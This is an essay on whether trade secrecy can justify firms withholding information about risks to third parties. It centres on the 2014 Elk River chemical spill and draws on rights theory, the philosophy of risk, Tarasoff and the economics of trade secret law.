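# Can trade secrecy justify withholding information about risks to third parties?

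## What is a trade secret, and whom does the right bind?

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Recipes, manufacturing processes, customer lists and source code can all qualify. Most countries let the holder sue people who steal such information or pass it on in breach of confidence. The usual moral defenses of that right concern competitors who would use the information without doing the work to develop it. But firms sometimes also hold information about dangers to third parties, meaning people exposed to a firm's risks who are not its customers, employees, investors or contractors. A reason for withholding information from competitors may not be a reason for withholding it from third parties, though the two are easily confused, as a chemical spill in West Virginia shows.

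### The Elk River spill

On the morning of January 9, 2014, residents of Charleston, West Virginia, complained of a chemical smell. State inspectors traced it to a riverside tank farm belonging to Freedom Industries, a chemical supplier. A liquid for washing coal was leaking from a corroded tank, through a broken containment wall and into the Elk River, about a mile and a half above the intake for the region's tap water. The water plant could not filter all of it out. Shortly after 6 p.m. the utility told some 300,000 people in nine counties not to use their water, and the ban lasted four to nine days, depending on the area. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed these events in *Chemical Spill Contaminates Public Water Supply in Charleston, West Virginia* (2016). Health officials reviewed the records of 369 emergency-room patients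 who had symptoms and reported contact with the water, though the hospitals could not confirm that the chemical was the cause.

In *CSB Re-Release of Freedom Industries Report*, the board's chair, Sutherland (2017), blamed the leak on missing inspections and maintenance, and put the volume at about 11,000 gallons. Secrecy did not cause the leak. It affected what people could find out afterwards, though even that effect is easy to overstate.

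Confidentiality claims don't explain the county's inadequate planning or a state inspector's mistake about the main chemical, crude MCHM. The chemical was on file with the state. Freedom had sent officials a form about it the previous February, WV Press reported, and the site could hold up to a million pounds of it, according to Mother Jones' *West Virginia Spill Exposes Disturbing Lack of Data About Hazardous Chemicals*. Asked how much planning the county had done for a leak, the president of the county commission answered, "Not enough." On the day of the spill, the inspector told the water company that MCHM was a flocculant, which water plants use routinely. It was actually a frothing agent, and the CSB listed the mistake among the reasons the warning to residents came late.

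Eastman Chemical Company, which made the MCHM, had tested its toxicity in the 1990s. Eastman's safety data sheet (the standard form on which a manufacturer lists a chemical's hazards) gave a single figure for swallowing it, the dose that killed half the test animals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used that figure to derive a "safe" level in drinking water of one part per million. Denison (2014), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, pointed out in the chronology *“Epic fail” in West Virginia chemical spill* that neither the 2005 nor the 2011 version of the sheet mentioned a 1990 study of repeated doses. Eastman at first treated its studies as proprietary and posted summaries only on January 16, a week after the spill.

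The company's reason was commercial. Eastman (2014) said it had spent a substantial amount on the studies and did not want competitors to have free use of data they had not helped fund. It also said it had wanted to avoid confusing the public while responders were issuing their own advice, and that it had given complete copies to the agencies that asked. In late January, Denison doubted that anyone outside Eastman had the full 1990 study. The CSB later found that health officials had Eastman's studies by the evening of January 10, which supports the company's account of the timing.

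So officials had access early, and independent scientists did not. Once the summaries came out, Jennifer Sass, a toxicologist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, noticed changes in body and organ weight even at the lowest dose. By her estimate, treating that dose as harmful would have cut the CDC's level by a factor of 40. Her alarm may have been excessive, though nobody could have known that in January 2014. *Freedom Industries MCHM Spill January 9, 2014* (Dorsey, 2014), testimony to Congress by one of the first state responders on site, described the existing data as incomplete but pointing to low toxicity. The National Toxicology Program's *West Virginia Chemical Spill* reports that the program's later studies reduced the uncertainty about the screening levels, and that birthweights showed no meaningful difference linked to the spill.

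On January 21, three days after the utility had lifted the last restrictions, Freedom told the state that the tank had contained a second chemical, which it called "PPH, stripped." In its data sheet for the product, Freedom listed the contents as "polyglycol ethers" and withheld the exact identity as proprietary. In *Yet another chemical identified as present in West Virginia chemical spill* (2014), Denison describes searching a large federal chemical database for the name that night and finding nothing. The next day Freedom told officials that PPH was a blend of two products made by Dow Chemical. Anyone could then look up Dow's own data sheets, which cited considerably more toxicity data than Freedom's, according to *Another new wrinkle on the “new” mystery chemical in West Virginia spill* (Denison, 2014).

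Trade secrecy may account for only about one day of the thirteen-day delay. Mike Dorsey, the responder who testified to Congress, told the Associated Press (2014) that he had heard from the company that an internal email mentioned the second chemical on the first day, but no one had read far enough down to see it.

### What the statutes protect

The main American definition comes from the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission issued in 1979 and amended in 1985, and that nearly every state has adopted. Information qualifies if it derives independent economic value, actual or potential, from the fact that people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and if the holder makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Congress used almost the same test in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets holders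 sue in federal court if their secrets relate to goods or services in interstate or foreign commerce. The European Union's Directive 2016/943 requires that the information be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it; that it have commercial value because it is secret; and that the person lawfully in control of it have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

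No office examines or registers trade secrets. A firm that writes "proprietary" on a document is making a claim that a court may test years later or never. Freedom's claim about PPH might have failed, because the ingredients were another company's catalog products and a government laboratory identified both MCHM and PPH in samples of the spilled liquid.

The law protects the holder of a trade secret against misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing the secret by improper means or in breach of a duty of confidence. The right therefore binds a thief, an employee who sells the secret, a contractor who breaks a confidentiality agreement, and a company that buys the secret from any of them while knowing, or having reason to know, where it came from. It does not bind someone who works out the secret independently or by taking apart a product they bought. Congress excluded independent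 derivation and reverse engineering from "improper means," and the EU directive lists both as lawful ways of acquiring a secret.

Trade secret law permits independent discovery and reverse engineering for good reasons. If independent discovery were unlawful, a firm could secretly monopolize a fact forever, and a second inventor would have no way of knowing that she was breaking the law. Reverse engineering is allowed partly because buyers are ordinarily free to study what they own. Permitting both also makes trade secrecy weaker than a patent. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974) when it allowed state trade secret law to coexist with federal patent law, reasoning that inventors with something clearly patentable would still prefer the stronger right.

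A patent works in nearly the opposite way to a trade secret. The inventor may exclude everyone, including independent inventors, generally for 20 years from the filing date, and in return must publish a description from which a skilled person could make and use the invention. Anyone could read in Nalco Chemical's patent on washing coal with MCHM, which the CSB cites, how the process worked and why Nalco thought the chemical less hazardous than older frothing agents. But patent law did not require anyone to publish the toxicity studies, and much of the evidence about the danger remained in a company's files.

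### A claim, a liberty and an immunity

A firm that appeals to its "right" to a trade secret could mean several things. In a 1913 article, *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for quite different relations between people, and he defined each one separately. Three of these relations matter here.

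- A has a *claim* against B that B do something, or refrain from it, if and only if B owes A a duty to do so.
- A has a *liberty* (Hohfeld wrote "privilege") against B to do something if and only if A owes B no duty to refrain from it.
- A has an *immunity* against B in some respect if and only if B lacks the legal power to change A's position in that respect.

Trade secret law gives the holder a claim against misappropriation, which imposes duties on rivals, employees and confidants. It does not follow that the holder has a liberty to stay silent, meaning no duty to disclose, or an immunity from compelled disclosure, meaning that no legislature or agency could create such a duty. One case in which a firm has the claim but lacks both the liberty and the immunity is enough to prove this.

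Freedom comes close to being that case. If the recipe for its blend met the legal definition of a trade secret, a competitor who bribed a Freedom employee for it on January 9 would have committed misappropriation. On the same day, Freedom had a duty to tell the state what had spilled, because West Virginia's rules require whoever reports a spill to give the types and quantities of material. The state's environmental department (WVDEP) found in its *Order Issued Under the Water Pollution Control Act* (2014) that Freedom had broken this rule by leaving out part of the mixture, and gave the company until 4 p.m. on January 22 to describe everything in the tank. According to the department's announcement, *Freedom verifies two chemicals (Crude MCHM, PPH) in tank*, Freedom answered that afternoon that the tank held 88.5 percent crude MCHM, 7.3 percent PPH and 4.2 percent water by weight. Freedom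 had neither a liberty to withhold the recipe from the state nor an immunity from the order, but the competitor would still have had a duty not to misappropriate the recipe until the figures became public.

Before the spill, by contrast, the federal workplace rule on chemical hazards did not require Eastman to run tests, and the company apparently had no duty to publish the full reports of those it had run. It therefore had a liberty to stay silent toward the public as well as a claim against rivals. That liberty existed because no rule required disclosure, and a legislature could have ended it without changing the claim. Firms also could not count on secrecy for information they had already reported to the federal government. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act as it stood in 2014, the Environmental Protection Agency had to release confidential business information it held if its head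 judged this necessary to protect health or the environment against an unreasonable risk. Denison urged the agency to use that provision for PPH.

Article 1 of the EU directive leaves in force any EU or national rule that requires holders to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to the authorities for reasons of public interest. A firm may still have some protection against compelled disclosure under other law, such as constitutional guarantees of property or speech, but it is then relying on those guarantees rather than on the directive, and it must show that they cover the disclosure in question.

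Publication destroys a trade secret, so anyone with reason to respect a firm's claim to one has some reason to hesitate before forcing the firm to publish it. That reason has to be weighed against the reasons for telling people, which may be stronger. It is also much weaker against confidential disclosure, in which the firm tells a regulator, an auditor or a doctor who must keep the information secret, because the firm's rivals then learn nothing.

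### Two kinds of information, and the ways it gets out

How well trade secret law fits a piece of information depends largely on what the information is about. Hazard information concerns whether a danger exists, how large it is, whom it threatens and how to guard against it. Competitive know-how is information that is valuable to a firm because its rivals don't have it. The decaying containment wall at Freedom's terminal was clearly hazard information. The company knew about the wall and had not repaired it, and learning of it would hardly have helped a rival make a better coal-washing product. Silence about such a hazard is worth money to a firm because neighbors, regulators and insurers would act if they knew. Trade secret statutes are written around information that others could profit from using, so they fit this kind of value poorly, although a determined lawyer could argue that an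 insurer profits too. Freedom's method of preparing PPH, by blending two Dow products and removing any sodium hydroxide, is closer to competitive know-how.

Some information belongs to both categories, and these are the hard cases. Eastman's studies gave evidence of how dangerous the water might be, and they would also have spared a competitor the cost of testing. On the night of the spill, the company gave responders a proprietary method for detecting MCHM in water, which was both know-how and a means of protecting people. The identity of PPH was part of a recipe, but it was also needed to find Dow's toxicity data. Classifying the information can't settle these cases, which depend on how much of it the people at risk need and how much of its commercial value would survive if they got it. A toxicologist, for example, could have used the names of the two Dow products without knowing the proportions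 or the method of preparation.

Information also leaves a firm by different routes. The firm may disclose it voluntarily, as Eastman did when it posted its studies. The state may compel disclosure, either to an authority or to the public; the January 22 order compelled disclosure to an authority, which then published the answer. Who receives the information matters as much as who decides to release it. An agency can set a safe level from a study that only it has seen, but outside scientists cannot then check the agency's reading, which was Denison's complaint about the CDC. An employee or contractor may also disclose information without the firm's permission. If someone at Freedom had read that email to the end and telephoned the state, the call might have been this kind of disclosure, and any duty of confidence would have been subject to the public-interest exceptions that legislators have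 added to trade secret law.

Moving from the claim against misappropriation to a liberty to stay silent about hazards, or to an immunity from having to reveal them, requires a further moral argument. Four justifications of trade secrecy might supply one. The incentive argument is that firms will pay to produce valuable information only if rivals cannot take it for free. The property argument is that a firm owns what its labor and investment have produced, including information, and may exclude others from it. The argument from unjust enrichment is that people who obtain a secret by theft or betrayal should not profit from someone else's work. Defenders of freedom of enterprise hold that the people who run a business may decide for themselves how to run it, including what they tell outsiders.

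## What is owed to people who bear a risk but never dealt with the firm?

Whether any of these arguments can justify silence about a hazard depends partly on what a firm owes the people it endangers. The residents of Charleston were customers of the water utility and had no dealings with Freedom Industries. Firms also endanger their own customers and workers, and sometimes withhold information about the risk from them, but these groups have some means of protecting themselves that third parties lack.

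### Third parties, customers and workers

A customer can refuse to buy a product or insist on a lower price, and a worker can ask for more money for dangerous work or quit. Either may find this hard. A worker who does not know that a solvent is toxic will not ask for extra pay for breathing it, and one who does know may need the job too much to argue. But both have made agreements with the firm whose terms could have reflected the risk. A resident downstream of a tank farm has made no agreement. The firm neither asked her to accept the risk nor pays her for it, and she may have to sell her house to escape it.

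In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Hansson (2018) distinguishes between people who bear a risk, people who benefit from it and people who decide about it. These roles can overlap, and a recreational rock climber has all three. The owners of a chemical plant who live in another state decide about the risk and benefit from it, while a resident next to the plant may bear the risk without doing either.

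*Imposed Risk Controversies*, a 1982 article in the Cato Journal, argues that residents have not accepted the dangers of a new technology that arrives where they already live, because they never made that choice. This answers firms that sometimes claim people who live near a plant have accepted its dangers. Someone who knowingly moves in later has less to complain about, though the firm may have imposed the risk on the previous owner. But this applies only if the newcomer knew about the danger, which a firm prevents by keeping it secret.

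The difference between what workers and third parties are owed can be overstated. Radiation standards have allowed workers higher exposures than members of the public, and the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection* (2001) urged more caution about this leniency. If that criticism is right, workers deserve more protection than they get, which doesn't reduce what third parties are owed.

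### A right not to be put at risk

Most people think they have a right not to be killed or injured. It is harder to say whether they also have a right not to be put *at risk* of either. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a rights-violating harm could be and still violate someone's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). If only probabilities above some threshold count, somebody has to say where the threshold lies. Nozick doubted that the rights tradition could supply one, since it sets no minimum value for theft, so that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights.

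In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) defends a right against all risks of harm, however small, by denying that the right is absolute. Putting someone at risk infringes her right, but is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on her. McCarthy measures the burden by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 0.1 chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a certain one-unit harm. Very little good is therefore needed to justify a drive in the country. Speeding needs much more, such as getting help for a critically injured passenger, and no ordinary purpose could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

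One of McCarthy's examples resembles the Elk River case. Smith has a noxious chemical and doesn't want to pay for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbor will bear a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people will each bear a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. The river puts each person in less danger than the pond would put the neighbor, but the expected number of deaths is one, compared with 0.00001 for the pond. If people had a right only against high risks, Smith might infringe nobody's right by using the river. McCarthy thinks the million small infringements add up to a strong objection, though he concedes that it is notoriously unclear how rights aggregate.

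This account's requirement of consent leads to a duty to inform. McCarthy holds that even when the benefits justify a risk, whoever imposes it ought to seek consent first, unless doing so would be unduly onerous. Seeking consent would often be unduly onerous for a firm, which may not know who will bear the risk or may have too many people to ask. McCarthy does not discuss notice separately, but telling people is much easier than asking them, because one announcement can reach a whole town and the firm need not wait for replies. So a burden that excuses a firm from seeking consent will often not excuse it from giving notice.

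Another option is compensation. Paying everyone in advance for every small risk would be prohibitively expensive, so McCarthy proposes that whoever imposes a risk should compensate only the people it actually harms. A reliable guarantee of compensation makes up for the risk as fully as an advance payment would. It doesn't require anyone to know the probability of harm, but someone must know who harmed whom.

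It may be impossible to tell from the injuries alone whether a chemical caused them. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to 5 of every 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify all the victims. The second raises the number of leukemia cases from about 10 to 15. Researchers can detect the increase, but nobody can tell which five patients would have stayed healthy without the exposure. The third raises lung cancer from 100 cases to 105, which researchers cannot distinguish from chance. Victims of the third chemical would have no case without other evidence, such as the manufacturer's own toxicity tests. Even those tests would prove only that the chemical was dangerous, not that it caused a particular person's cancer, so a warning before exposure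 is worth far more to these people than a right to sue afterwards.

A firm might also put someone at risk without ever harming or frightening her. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that this can still wrong her because it takes away some of her options. He compares it to laying a trap on a path, which removes her option of walking there safely even if she goes another way. He grants that a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who lives and works in a city. Sebok, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, was not persuaded that a risk reduces the victim's autonomy if she is unaware of it. In a 2018 Jotwell review of Oberdiek's later book, Kenneth Simons gave the example of a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. The surgeon has plainly wronged her, yet none of her choices has become more dangerous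 than the others, because the sponge may kill her at any time whatever she does.

Simons's example is a good objection to the claim that lost options explain why risks are wrong. It also shows how much information can matter. The patient has no useful choice only because she doesn't know about the sponge. If she knew, she could ask a surgeon to remove it. Likewise, a marked trap still blocks the path, but people can walk around it. A firm that hides a hazard takes away options that people would have had despite the hazard.

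### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The contractualist T. M. Scanlon holds in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that right actions are those we can justify to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. He compares individuals' objections one by one instead of adding them up, so that many small benefits cannot together outweigh one person's death.

Risk makes this comparison difficult. Suppose a plant brings a modest benefit to each of 300,000 people and will kill one of them, chosen by chance. Before anyone knows who will die, each person weighs a modest benefit against a 1 in 300,000 chance of death, and might well accept the plant. Afterwards one person is dead, and nobody else would have lost nearly as much if the plant had never opened. Philosophers call these the *ex ante* and *ex post* perspectives. Johann Frick defends the first in *Contractualism and Social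 Risk*. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the second as tenable, while recognizing that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents the choice as a dilemma in which the *ex post* perspective makes most public policy hard to justify and the *ex ante* perspective may reduce contractualism to cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to escape the dilemma by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

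The dispute matters less for disclosure than for the risky activity itself. One principle would let firms keep quiet about serious hazards whenever silence is profitable. Another would require them to warn people when a warning would help and cost little. Before an accident, every resident has better prospects under the second principle. After an accident, someone whose liver was damaged by contaminated water can object that a phone call would have spared her. Disclosure would impose losses on the firm's owners, and perhaps on employees whose jobs depend on the secret. Those losses could in some cases be large, but a few lost sales do not justify leaving someone to suffer liver damage.

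The two perspectives support somewhat different duties. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should get reasonable compensation. Someone who holds the ex ante view can therefore defend disclosure more easily as a way to avoid harm than as evidence for a later compensation claim.

Suikkanen also objects that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant facts about who the victim is. Such views could give a firm a reason not to investigate. If it knows that one well in a thousand is contaminated, each household can complain only of a small risk, but once it finds out which one, one family has an overwhelming complaint. Under a better rule, from Oberdiek's book as Simons describes it, people must take reasonable care to investigate before they act, and the size of a risk depends on the evidence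 a reasonable person would have had. Without some duty to investigate, a duty to inform would be of little use, because a firm could satisfy it by knowing nothing.

### Fair exchange and cost-benefit reasoning

Like McCarthy, Hansson starts from a right against risk that other considerations can override. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he proposes that we may put someone at risk as part of a fair arrangement in which people impose risks on one another and that person benefits overall. I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way, and we both get to use the roads. The exchange doesn't have to involve the same risks or the same people. Residents near a chemical plant don't put its owners in any comparable danger, but they may benefit from electricity and medicines whose production endangers people elsewhere.

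Someone could gain from such an arrangement without knowing about it, so the duty to inform follows less directly here. But the people who run a plant have an interest in believing that the arrangement is fair, and outsiders cannot correct them without knowing the risks. Residents also cannot vote for tank inspections or object to a permit if they don't know the tanks exist.

In cost-benefit analysis, a risk is justified if its total benefits exceed its total costs. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version in law. On the usual reading, it is negligent not to take a precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected harm it would prevent. Warning people is a precaution like any other. If 300,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the expected number of deaths is three. A notice that led half of them to avoid the danger would save 1.5 lives on average, and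 the firm should issue it unless disclosure would cost more than those lives are worth.

Hansson objects that this kind of sum ignores who gains and who loses. He imagines a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the health risks. The neighbors bear all of those risks and receive only a small share of the benefits. Similarly, if a secret were valuable enough, its value to the firm's customers and shareholders could outweigh the deaths of any number of neighbors who might have moved away had they known. Anyone who finds this intolerable has to give the neighbors' claims some protection from being outweighed. But much secrecy is unjustified even under cost-benefit reasoning, the least friendly of these approaches to individual rights, because warnings often cost little.

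### Why bargaining fails when one side does not know

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining were costless, the parties to such a conflict would reach an efficient arrangement themselves, whichever of them had the legal right. Suppose a plant's fumes cause its neighbors $100,000 of expected harm a year, and a filter would cost $60,000 a year. If the neighbors have a right to clean air, the plant will buy the filter, because paying them to put up with the fumes would cost more. If the plant has a right to emit, the neighbors will pay for the filter, because it costs less than the harm. The plant gets a filter either way, and the law affects only who pays for it.

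Now suppose the neighbors don't know the fumes are harmful. If the plant has the right to emit, the neighbors will offer nothing for a filter. If they have a right to clean air, they may sell the plant permission to emit for $5,000, thinking the plant is paying them to tolerate a smell. Either way, the plant installs no filter, and it and its neighbors together are $40,000 a year worse off than they could be.

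Whether the plant has an interest in telling its neighbors about the danger depends on whether it needs their permission to emit. If it does, it saves $55,000 a year by keeping quiet, whereas a plant that is free to emit might even gain by revealing the danger and asking the neighbors to pay for the filter. The firm therefore has the strongest motive for secrecy, and is least likely to disclose voluntarily, where its neighbors have the strongest legal protection.

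Information alone would not make bargaining work in a city. Coase himself stressed that negotiation is costly, and each of 300,000 residents could leave it to the others to pay. Some people would also consider the result unfair. *Joanne Linnerooth-Bayer looks at whether risk can be traded globally* describes proposals to let communities bid for compensation in return for hosting hazardous waste. Almost all attempts met strong opposition, and egalitarian critics object that such sites end up among the poor, who will accept compensation that richer people would refuse. In practice, residents mostly have to rely on regulators and elected officials, who need the information too.

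### Tarasoff and the limits of confidence

A firm could accept all this and still argue that its duty to keep a secret is stronger. A California court rejected that argument even for therapists, who have better grounds for it than almost anyone.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they held him briefly but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed her parents to pursue a claim against the therapists. It held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards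 of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the person, telling the police or taking other steps. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," but that the therapist should disclose no more than necessary, and do so discreetly.

The case for disclosure is stronger against a firm than against a therapist. A therapist who speaks betrays the trust of a patient, whereas a firm that reveals its own secret usually betrays no one. The firm's position is harder if the secret belongs to a supplier. The firm also often created the danger, unlike the therapist.

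In other respects, the case for a duty to warn is weaker here than in Tarasoff. Tarasoff was one identifiable person facing a deliberate threat to her life. A chemical plant more often imposes a small chance of harm on many strangers, and some of the evidence may be doubtful. McCarthy's river example suggests that the number of people at risk can make up for the small risk to each, but the court did not decide that. Tarasoff could also have been warned without making Poddar's treatment public, whereas a firm that warns a whole city may inform its competitors at the same time. This last difference is a good reason to consider what the firm has to reveal and to whom, but a poor reason for telling nobody, since the firm can give residents only what they need and keep the details for confidential disclosure.

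### Objections to a duty to inform

All activity imposes some risk, so a duty to announce every risk would be absurd. It would require people to warn their neighbors before lighting a gas stove. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that this sort of problem seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can say how large a risk must be to matter. Holm finds serious practical difficulties both in setting a threshold and in McCarthy's alternative of requiring compensation for every infringement.

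That is a difficulty for the theory of rights, but less of one for a duty to inform. Hansson rejects a general requirement of actual consent because it would give everyone a veto over everyone else's driving and heating, and so produce "a society of stalemates." Telling people about a risk gives nobody a veto, and the worst result of a broad duty to inform would be a flood of trivial notices. A rough idea of which risks are worth mentioning would be enough to avoid this, and people already know about most everyday risks, such as traffic.

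A warning may only frighten people who can do nothing about the danger, and McCarthy notes that a person who knows of a risk and fears it may need more compensation than one who bears the same risk unawares. Too many warnings may also lead people to ignore the important ones. A firm should consider these effects when it decides how to tell people about a risk, but they deserve some suspicion as an argument for not telling people at all, since the firm benefits if people aren't alarmed. People who can't avoid a danger may still be able to lobby against it, insure against it or keep medical records to support a later claim. If a public warning would cause panic, the firm can still tell the health authorities.

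A more fundamental objection is that firms owe people safety, not information. On this view, a firm should remove an unjustified risk even if it has disclosed it, and neighbors have no complaint about a justified risk even if they don't know of it. The first claim is right, since a firm that announces that its tank is about to burst still has to fix the tank. Compensation afterwards may not be enough either. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, argues that it is wrong to impose some risks of harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair.

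The second half assumes that the firm has judged the risk correctly. Hansson points out that for a layperson, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. Van de Poel (2025) observes that decisions about risk involve moral uncertainty as well as factual uncertainty, for instance about whether to seek the greatest good overall or give priority to individual rights. A firm's engineers may know more than anyone about its valves, but they have no special authority on the moral question, and the firm has money at stake in the answer. Other people need the information to check the firm's factual and moral judgments. They also need it because safety measures sometimes fail, and by then it may be too late to tell them what is in the tank.

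### A test for disclosure

How much a firm should disclose depends, on any of these accounts, on the following considerations.

- **Seriousness:** how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how many people would suffer it, and whether they share in the benefits. The firm should go by the evidence it has or could get with reasonable effort, without waiting for proof. An airline that suspects a serious engine defect should delay the flight even if the engine may turn out to be sound.
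- **Usefulness:** what people could do with the information that they could not do without it. They might take precautions, bargain, object politically or prove a claim. Information that is useless to a resident may be very useful to a doctor or regulator.
- **Cost of disclosing:** what the firm and everyone else would lose if the firm disclosed the information in the least revealing form that would still be useful. Lost sales count, and so do needless fear and any help the information would give to an attacker.

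The more serious the risk and the more useful the information, the higher the cost of disclosure must be to justify silence. A cost-benefit analyst would accept silence if that cost exceeded the expected benefit even slightly, but on McCarthy's view it would have to exceed the benefit by enough to justify infringing a right.

Many cases are easy to decide. Suppose a factory stores a toxic gas. Its neighbors need to know what the gas is, how far a leak could spread, what the alarm sounds like and whether to stay indoors when they hear it. Telling them would do the firm little harm. The fire department also needs to know where the shutoff valves are, but the firm probably shouldn't publish their location. The catalyst that makes the factory profitable may be worth millions to a competitor, but if it poses no danger of its own, knowing what it is won't help anybody protect themselves.

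## Does the incentive argument cover information about hazards?

According to the incentive argument, the public will go without some worthwhile inventions if rivals can take valuable information for free. This is a serious reason to let a firm hide a recipe from a competitor, but it supports letting the firm hide a danger from its neighbors only if telling them would discourage invention in the same way.

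### Why secrecy might encourage invention

In 1949 Harshaw Chemical, a division of Kewanee Oil, began research on synthetic crystals that detect radiation. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a crystal 17 inches across, which nobody had done before. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements later left for Bicron, a competitor formed in August 1969. By April 1970 Bicron had grown a 17-inch crystal too. Kewanee sued, and in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* the Supreme Court reinstated an order that barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of Kewanee's claimed secrets.

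Harshaw had needed 17 years, and Bicron needed about eight months. Information like this is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. A copier has no research costs to recover and can charge less, so the price may fall too low for the inventor to recover its own. A firm that expects this will not do the research, even if the result would be worth more to society than it cost. A right against misappropriation blocks the cheapest kind of copying for a while, which may give the inventor enough time to recover its costs.

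Patents solve the same problem for inventions that qualify, and the Court thought trade secret law would encourage work on those that don't. As Lemley (2008) points out in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, patents cannot cover a customer list, a business plan or the knowledge that some approach does not work. They also take years to obtain. In 2007 a large patent case that went to trial cost each side a median of $5 million in legal fees, compared with $1.75 million for a large trade secret case.

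Some defenders of trade secret law don't rely on the incentive argument. Risch (2007), in *Why Do We Have Trade Secrets?*, calls the incentive to innovate a "very minor" justification, because firms could still keep information secret without legal protection. For example, a company that saw demand for tax software would write the program anyway and hide the source code as well as it could.

### Guards, fences and relatives

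For Risch, the main benefit of the law is that firms spend less on guarding their secrets and rivals spend less on trying to get at them. Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, had already modeled the firm's side of this. A firm can lose its secret through theft or another legal wrong, with probability *p*, or through an accident or reverse engineering, with probability *q*. It lowers *p* by spending an amount *x* on guards, and *q* by spending *y* on, say, making its product harder to take apart. If the loss of the secret would cost it *L*, the firm minimizes

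(*p* + *q* − *pq*)*L* + *x* + *y*,

where the expression in brackets is the chance of losing the secret one way or the other. It adds guards until another dollar spent on them would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar.

Suppose a firm has a secret worth $10 million, and theft is the only danger to it. Without legal protection, the chance of theft is 30 percent. Guards costing $1 million would cut that to 10 percent and reduce expected losses by $2 million, so the firm hires them. If the threat of a lawsuit alone cuts the chance to 10 percent, and guards would lower it only to 5 percent, they would reduce expected losses by just $500,000, so the firm doesn't hire them.

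Companies do seem to behave like this. In a 1970 case, DuPont was building a chemical plant, and until the roof was on, competitors could have worked out its secret process from the air. A federal appeals court held that photographing the plant from an airplane was misappropriation, which spared DuPont the "enormous expense" of a temporary roof. Lemley also cites Robert Sherwood's 1990 study of business in Mexico and Brazil, where the law gave secrets little protection. Firms there were wary of using outside manufacturers, and some built walls or hired relatives over more capable strangers. One of Risch's clients equipped its development center in China with fingerprint scanners, special locks and computers with almost no internet access, none of which it used in the United States.

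The law may also encourage sharing. An inventor who wants $1 million for an idea must explain it before a buyer can judge whether it is worth the money, but a buyer who has heard the explanation no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962. Lemley argues that trade secret law partly solves it because the inventor can explain the idea in confidence and sue a listener who uses it without paying. In *Kewanee*, the Court similarly expected that without legal protection firms would hoard their processes instead of licensing them.

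In *The Economic Structure of Trade Secret Law*, Chiang (2025) considers the law's primary economic purpose to be reducing spending on guards and similar countermeasures. If the purpose were to reward invention, it would be hard to explain why inventors must keep taking precautions after they have made the invention, or why rivals are liable only for improper conduct.

### Does it work?

The legal scholar Robert Bone argued in 1998 that no theory justified a separate law of trade secrets, and that contract law could serve most of its purposes. After sixteen years of replies, he was still skeptical in *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law* (2014). *The Trade Secret-Contract Interface* (2018), a post on the law blog Written Description, sets out his main objections. He argues that patents already give some indirect reward for unpatentable inventions, and that firms have ordinary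 commercial reasons to gather commercial information. He also argues that secrecy draws investment away from patentable inventions and leads some firms to hide inventions they would otherwise have patented and so published. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who agreed with the result in *Kewanee*, had made a similar point there, and suspected that Harshaw's crystals might be one such hidden invention. Bone also thinks that when defenders of the law count the savings on guards, they leave out the cost of detecting misappropriation and going to court over it.

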